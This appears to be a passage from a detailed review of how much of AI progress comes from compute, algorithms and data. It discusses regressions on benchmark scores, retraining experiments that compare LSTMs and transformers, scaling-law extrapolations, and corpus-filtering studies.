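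The rates for single thresholds ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest came from comparing xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold about a week later with much less. The gap arose because xAI had been less efficient, not because anyone had made a huge discovery that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

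Scher's check on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows a different problem, which is that higher running costs can offset part of the saving in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, close to what a rate of 60× predicts. But the newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers and so produces many more tokens. Scher thinks this matters little for judging risk, since a single answer is cheap either way. It matters more for dividing credit between compute and algorithms.

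### Why the frontier needs more compute and a fixed score needs less

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. The best language models improved mainly because developers used more compute, yet the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The score $y$ comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, with a correction for guessing. They fitted this equation:

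$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, and $C$ is now training compute. $\delta$ is the progress that all developers shared in a period, $\nu$ is a developer's lasting advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is peculiar to one model. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 30 percent to about 49 percent. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and $10^{0.88}$ is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times more compute to match a typical result from the last. That is about 3.4× a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last.

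Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues call a company's advantage "secret sauce", but their equation does not distinguish a clever algorithm from better training data or access to a strong teacher model.

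Their equation breaks the two kinds of progress into parts, measured here in log-odds and rounded:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest training run to reach 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress is worth 0.7 in both columns, the equivalent of about 7.5 times more compute. At the frontier, developers used better methods but also multiplied compute by about 5,000, a much larger factor, and the score rose from 30 to 85 percent. In the other column the score rose only from 17 to 18 percent, so better methods could replace compute. Shared progress and the developer's advantage were together worth 1.5, the equivalent of about 80 times more compute. A small part of that went into the slightly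 higher score, and the rest allowed compute to fall 50-fold. The same progress in methods is therefore small compared with the growth of the largest training runs, but large for someone who wants last year's abilities with much less compute.

Mertens and colleagues say that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This figure is compute's share of the performance level a model reached (77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5), and it depends on where the scale starts. The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model that large.

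That last result may mean the compute figure is wrong. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A commenter on Scher's post puts it at about $2 \times 10^{26}$, a twentieth as much. With that figure, compute at the frontier grew about 250-fold, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without models that relied on such estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute contributed 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. The conclusion that compute mattered most still holds, but the factor of 5,000 is doubtful.

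The estimated contribution of compute also depends on $\beta$. Most of the 809 models are small, and many are variants of the same few base models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, $\beta$ fell from 0.79 to 0.47. At that value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5 points at the frontier, which is still more than half but leaves more that better methods could explain. The size of shared progress is also uncertain. For all 122 models from major developers, the estimate is only about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

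Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold saving, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The compute recorded for Minitron, about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, is far too little to include training the larger model, so the saving shows only how little compute a company needs to make a small model when it already owns a good larger one.

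### When compute and good methods go together

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection. The 2024 equation for language models assumes that everyone has equally good methods in any given year, which nobody believes. Laboratories also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. To show why this matters, Whitfill simplifies the equation to a single input, data:

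$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t - \beta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. It affects the loss, but no dataset records it. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the benefit of a year divided by the benefit of more data.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because rich companies can afford both, the regression attributes some of the benefit of good methods to data. This makes the estimate of $\beta$ too large and the effect of the date too small, so the regression understates progress. But a laboratory with better methods may instead need less data to release a leading product, while a weaker rival makes up the difference with scale. The regression then underestimates the benefit of data and overstates progress.

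Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between good methods and large datasets, using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, but the error can be large in either direction.

To find out which direction is more likely, Whitfill compared two values of $\beta$. Experiments that hold the method fixed, such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues, give about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor should not be taken literally, because the two values measure different things. The 2024 equation leaves out $E$, so its exponents describe the fall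 in the whole loss, most of which no amount of training can remove. In the corrected formula for Chinchilla, the exponent is 0.37, yet 1 percent more data would cut that model's total loss by only about 0.014 percent. Leaving out $E$ therefore makes $\beta$ look small, but it should shrink $\beta_{\text{year}}$ in about the same proportion. The rate of progress is the ratio of the two, so the omission should have little effect on it.

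Whitfill's objection applies less to some of the later studies. Mertens and colleagues include a separate term for each major developer, which controls for lasting differences between those companies but not for differences between one company's models. *Rosetta Stone* estimates $k$ from models that share a training recipe, but relies on only 12 of them. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign methods or compute at random. Failing that, researchers could look for an outside event that changed how much compute some laboratories had without changing the quality of their methods.

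### Post-training, tuned benchmarks and a best guess

The studies also handle post-training badly, in ways that bias their estimates in opposite directions. The 2024 language study measured only pre-training, so it misses any gains from post-training. Scher's benchmark scores include those gains, but the compute figures generally exclude the compute used to achieve them. Scher believes that for most of the models, post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

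Benchmark tuning would make progress look faster than it is. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published their own scores with benchmarks on which they had not. Models seemed 0.12 capability units better on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison would miss tuning that raised scores in both groups, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment suggests that practice on one multiple-choice test also helps with others.

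Converted to a yearly rate, the estimates look like this:

| Study | Measure | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | Smallest training run to reach a score | 16× to 57× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.4× |

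Anson Ho, who led both studies cited under his name, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He found that estimates for pre-training ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year when every study's uncertainty was included. Ho called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for the 2024 paper. He also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code, but that it had little effect on the numbers. A recalculation with newer data left the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to 1.5×–64×.

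There was even less evidence on post-training. Anthropic had published an informal figure of 3× a year without giving its reasoning, and an Epoch AI analysis had found that early reasoning models performed on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about ten times more compute. Ho's best guess for all of training was 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

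Ho defends "several times a year" by pointing out that quite different methods keep producing rates of that order. This agreement is some evidence for the estimate, but many of the studies use the same published compute figures and share the weakness that methods and compute improved together. In a more direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, which Ho translates into a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

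A rate of 10× a year also implies, implausibly, that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the differences in design between the two can explain so large a gain. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data, and that a few changes in design became more valuable as training runs grew.

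## Retraining experiments that compare old and new language-model designs

Ho suspects that a few design changes became more valuable as training runs grew, and experiments should be able to test this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained language models with old and new designs on the same web text and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. The team has since revised many of the paper's figures.

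### Changing one part at a time

The team began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and compared how much compute each version of the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is high, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%, but it was the lowest that all the versions could reach.

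| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87× |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Encoding by fixed waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

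Each of these changes gave less than a twofold improvement. New components generally show smaller gains in later comparisons than in the papers that introduced them, and Gundlach and colleagues also measured smaller gains than originally claimed.

The gains shrink further when the changes are combined. The team built a "retro" transformer with four older components, close to the 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the expected gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

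The figure of 1.33 is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. The result for the whole step is more certain, since individual runs give 5.9×, which is also far below 21.7×.

### The transformer's growing lead

A gain of 7.9× is tiny beside 22,000×, so the team checked whether it grows with scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They then subtracted their estimate of the unavoidable loss, 1.9, and fitted a power law, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, to the rest:

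| Design | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Ten times more compute removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss for either transformer, but only 14 percent for the LSTM. The difference compounds. To find how much compute $C'$ an LSTM would need to match a retro transformer trained with compute $C$, one sets the two losses equal:

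$$74.9\,C^{-0.089} = 39.7\,(C')^{-0.067}$$

Google's smaller original transformer took about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train in 2017. By the equation, an LSTM would need roughly 90 times as much at that scale. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow, leading models used about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by 2023, and an LSTM would need roughly 1,300 times as much at that scale. Both calculations use the same transformer design, so its advantage grew about fourteenfold from the increase in scale alone.

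### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The factor of 1,300 assumes that developers divided their compute well between model size and data, which they did not do before 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised them to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

At $10^{22}$ FLOP, this rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. That is roughly one token per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

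The mistake cost almost nothing at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues made it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule gains about 1 percent at $10^{19}$ FLOP and 20 percent at $10^{20}$, but about sevenfold at $10^{23}$. For 2023 compute they put the gain at 3.7×, which leaves 352× for the change from the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule. Everything else together contributes 2.6×, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, for which the team took a gain of 2× from other papers. The reconstruction is therefore

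$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The factors are rounded. On a logarithmic scale, the three parts are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, so the transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88 percent of the total.

The 3.7× gain from rebalancing is based on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. The corrected constants give a gain of only about 2.3×. The total and the 88 percent stay the same, because the team got 352 by dividing the transformer's whole lead by the gain from rebalancing. A smaller gain from rebalancing therefore means a larger one from the transformer.

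The reconstructed total is smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small inventions could explain the difference. But the two totals come from different methods and text, and the earlier one was very uncertain, so there is no particular reason to expect them to agree.

### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's efficiency advantage grows roughly as the cube root of compute, and frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year. But the models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so progress measured against them is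 zero. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore keep recording rapid algorithmic progress for decades without any new inventions.

The experiments suggest that researchers made two important design changes, five years apart, and that growing compute then increased their benefit. The smooth trend in the statistical studies therefore need not reflect a steady supply of new ideas, because performance can improve continuously even when designs change abruptly. The transformer's lead would have stayed at 90× if compute had stopped growing in 2017, so the rise to 1,300× required both the design and the growth in compute.

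Forethought used figures from the paper's first version to estimate that, with compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months when compute grew. Nearly all the progress with fixed compute still comes from adopting the transformer.

Researchers might have invented different methods if compute had not grown, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because runs were getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have concentrated on getting more from small runs, as academic laboratories partly do today. Retraining experiments can test only methods that someone developed, so they cannot show what researchers would have invented instead.

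### Which inventions need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. Using published results, they classed the transformer (a gain of 20× to 50×) and mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation (about 1.7× each) as compute-independent.

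They then tested some of the inventions on two small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps:

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the chip, which saves time (320 minutes instead of 484 for the larger model) but barely reduces the number of operations. Multi-query attention saves memory by having parts of the attention mechanism share stored values. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

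Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their classification. Multi-query and sparse attention improve with model size, but the supposedly scale-independent changes get worse, and their combined gain falls by half. The experiments also cover only two model sizes. In addition, the table conflicts with the paper's definition of gain. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1. Correcting this error would strengthen the case that they depend on scale, but the error makes the exact numbers hard to trust.

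Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, and infers that researchers need a lot of compute to find the best ideas. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips.

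Mixture-of-experts is probably a compute-dependent invention, although Gundlach and colleagues treated its efficiency gain as a constant 2×. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that its efficiency advantage over dense transformers grows with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a very sparse design. To check this, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text.

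Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the reconstruction from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. Not all of that increase belongs to the years before 2023, because Tian and colleagues' design came later. But if the gain keeps growing, even a comparison with dense transformers will show some progress each year.

### Small runs and a long extrapolation

The experiments ran for three days on eight graphics chips, and every claim about 2023 is extrapolated from them. Ho largely accepts the argument about scale in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. Its largest runs used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and its curve must extend to about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP before it matches a transformer from 2023.

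The total is therefore highly sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by 25 percent either way, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still gives the earlier total of 6,930×, about twice the current one. In the revision, the share of the two big changes fell only from 89 to 88 percent of the logarithm of the total. The conclusion that these two changes account for most of the measured gain is much more secure than any estimate of the gain's size.

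Poor tuning could also have made the LSTM look weaker than it is. The team followed a strong recipe from 2017, searched for the best learning rate at each size, and found that two layers did worse than one. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that matches the gain from about eight times more compute, which is as large as the transformer's entire lead at small scale. If one setting can matter that much, others may too. For example, the LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer learned from passages of 128. Nobody has put as much work into scaling the old LSTM as developers have put into transformers over the years.

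A redesigned LSTM does far better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, including the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, made 672 training runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at every level of compute they tested, from about $10^{18}$ to nearly $10^{23}$ FLOP. Like the original LSTM, it carries a memory forward, but it can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Its memory layers alternate with the same kind of simple layer that transformers use. Because its memory needs less compute than attention, a larger network can be trained with the same total compute.

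This does not show that the LSTM of 2012 could have competed, since the xLSTM incorporates much that researchers learned from transformers. It does suggest that the old design scaled badly for some reason other than carrying a memory forward. If so, the break in 2017 was with a particular network, and the older line of research could later become competitive again.

Small experiments can also miss useful inventions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a change called Canon layers that showed no reliable benefit in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, it improved results in every setting tested. The paper's explanation is that the smaller comparison was not sensitive enough to detect the gain. Gundlach and colleagues used models hundreds of times smaller still, so some of their low figures for individual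 components may be underestimates.

They treat the difference between the modern and retro transformers as the same at every scale because the fitted exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, are so close. But if the small difference between the exponents is real, the modern design's advantage nearly doubles between $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that changes to a transformer can alter its scaling exponent. The researchers tuned each design separately and added layers during training. The gain over a standard transformer was 1.55× at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 1.8× at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and they project 2.7× at $10^{25}$. They also trained a model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss matched the predicted curve. These gains are modest,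 and much smaller than the gain from replacing the LSTM.

### Byrnes's estimate and the cheap copy of GPT-2

Drawing on these experiments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a guess of 2× for everything they left out. He counts better data, longer context windows, tuning for particular chips and post-training separately.

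Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress is about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 percent before its engineers bring it back to 60. The company could call this a 1.5× gain in algorithms, but measurements of the growth in compute already include it.

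As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

$$6 \text{ (hardware)} \times 5 \text{ (algorithms)} \times 2.5 \text{ (tuning for chips)} \times 8 \text{ (data)} = 600$$

The breakdown is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend, and 20× for algorithms with 2× for data would fit the total equally well. Chen and colleagues' results offer a slightly firmer comparison. Their model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about 20 times less compute, but it was only 1.8 times as efficient as their own standard transformer. Everything else that had changed since 2020, including the data, accounts for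 the remaining factor of about 11.

Byrnes first estimated 3× to 5×, and revised his essay after commenters raised several objections. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023. That answers the objection for the paper, but not for an estimate that runs to 2026. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, since it lets a small model do what once took a large one. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning matters, but says the claims he disputes are about pre-training.

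The most awkward objection is to Byrnes's view that the 2024 statistical trend is mostly an artefact of the growing gap between LSTMs and transformers. The study's data include many transformers from different years and with different amounts of compute. If later transformers had been no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the regression should in principle have found no progress after the switch from LSTMs. Byrnes replies that everyone agrees later models are better at equal compute, and that the dispute is about how much better. The commenter concedes that the data may be too noisy to settle this, because later models usually had more compute as well.

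## Evidence on the contribution of data

Byrnes could only guess how much of nanochat's saving came from better data. The claim that data matters more than algorithms is older than large language models. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several learning methods to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the weakest method trained on a billion words beat the best one trained on a million. Research on scaling laws later confirmed that more text keeps helping. But Banko and Brill's task was unusually well suited to adding data, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers and nobody has to label them. The methods were also too similar to show what a much better one could do.

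Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalised the claim in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009). They advised researchers to use the text that people already produce instead of waiting for specially annotated examples, much as pre-training does now. They also argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. This second argument has held up poorly, because neural networks later outperformed the tables of word counts they favoured.

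In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the dates of six AI breakthroughs with the dates of the key algorithm and dataset behind each. On average the breakthroughs came 18 years after the algorithm but less than three years after the dataset. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on which algorithm counts as the key one. For GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of 2014, Wissner-Gross chose the convolutional network of 1989, which is 25 years earlier. Counting from AlexNet (2012) would give two years. The long delays may also have been due to slow computers, which the comparison doesn't consider. It also covers only successes, and so leaves out datasets that led nowhere.

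### Millidge's case against "algorithmic progress"

The AI researcher Beren Millidge revived the argument in August 2025. Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", and Millidge holds that much of this algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls Millidge's argument the best one for that view.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. According to Millidge, their designs and training procedures are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's data would have taken vastly more compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection of text, including a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and factual questions. Millidge compares this to drilling a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure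 material, such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on it.

The comparison is not an experiment, since Qwen3 also had more compute and a different kind of post-training.

The argument also fits some estimates of progress better than others. Ho's 2024 study measured loss on ordinary text, and practice at mathematics problems would hardly reduce that loss. The study attributed most of the gain to models needing less data rather than fewer parameters. Millidge would expect this, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

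Millidge proposed a better test in which old and new model designs are each trained on old and new data with the same compute. He was confident that the data would matter more than the design.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of that test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public corpus of training text. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, cover the network's design, the optimiser and the training settings. The first corpus, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from much broader crawls of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model.

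Patel and Han trained models using combinations of these, with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They could not fairly compare losses, because a model tends to do best on text like its own training data. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 65 percent of the sum of the two gains.

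If the gains were independent they would multiply to 44×. But Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If they measured each separate gain against the 2019 starting point, the results look like this:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1× | 12× |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7× | 15× |

The new corpus adds a factor of 4 when the new recipe is already in use, but the new recipe adds only a factor of 1.25 when the new corpus is already in use. The two improvements seem to overlap a good deal.

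Patel and Han nevertheless describe them as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the corpus and another for the recipe explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a high percentage mainly reflects large separate effects. For the four entries above, adding the effects on a logarithmic scale would explain about 94 percent of the variation, even though the joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains. The 88 percent also comes from a grid at a lower level of compute, with one training run per combination, so chance differences between runs could hide or mimic an interaction. Noise may also account for some of the threefold shortfall in the joint gain.

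Data still contributes more than recipes. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives about 7× for data and about 2.1× for recipes, and raises data's share to 72 percent. However, multiplying 12 by 3.7 does not give total progress.

The result also depends on the starting date. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the largest design change. A comparison that began in 2012 would probably attribute much more of the improvement to design changes.

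### What a small experiment misses

Patel and Han warn that better designs may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible. Millidge develops this point in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). QK-norm, for example, keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing so large that training becomes unstable. It has little effect on a small model's loss but is vital in a large model, so an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP would show almost no gain. Other changes made much longer contexts practical by reducing how much memory a model has to read for each token it generates. Short multiple-choice questions don't measure that benefit.

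The small scale may also understate the value of data, in a way that Patel and Han do not discuss. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the experiment mostly compares the quality of the corpora. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would need about 1.8 trillion tokens, or some 200 passes through OpenWebText, and the size of the newer corpora would then matter a great deal.

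The benchmarks probably overstate the contribution of data, because developers of recent corpora select text partly by whether it improves results on similar tests. Some of the 12× may therefore be the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of data at larger scales through a contest in choosing training data. The contest fixes the training recipe at each of five scales and varies only the text, which entrants select from 240 trillion tokens of web pages. In models with 7 billion parameters, changing only the details of the filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 35 to 44 percent. A model of this size trained on 280 billion tokens from the best corpus scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, with a seventh of the compute. Meta used its own recipe, so this comparison is not fully controlled,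 but both models are standard transformers.

The runs in the contest used up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP, a thousand times more than Patel and Han's. Corpora that were good for small models also tended to be good for larger ones. The correlation between scores at the smallest scale and scores at 7 billion parameters was 0.84, even though the larger runs used nearly 300 times more compute. This correlation doesn't show that the gain from a better corpus stays the same size as models grow.

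The contest also shows that the contributions of data and algorithms are hard to separate. The best filter was a simple program that scored documents by their words and pairs of words, and human judgments of quality were of limited use in finding good text. Inventing such a filter could reasonably count as algorithmic progress, since the web pages already existed.

### Whether large models still need filters

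Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), using a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models of various sizes for many passes on the raw sample and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text.

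For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw text and showed no sign of losing their lead. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order, and after enough training most of these additions improved the 330-million-parameter model. Shuffled text still contains some information about which words occur together. For example, a shuffled sentence about Paris and France still has the two words close to each other.

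This took a lot of compute, and the amount needed grows with the size of the collection. For all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text would overtake training on text passed through a common filter called RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pre-training runs, about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the projection is based on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Filtering should still help at present, though the best filter may become looser as runs grow. Li and colleagues' final corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion. A developer who filtered as strictly as Li and colleagues and had no other sources would have to repeat the text nearly nine times to train on that many tokens.

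*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, for German, several passes over a small, high-quality collection beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one, and that results were still improving after seven passes. Mohri and colleagues found that raw text gives better results only when a large enough model trains on it for long enough. The two findings can both be right, because the larger German collection got only one pass.

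### Data that models and experts write

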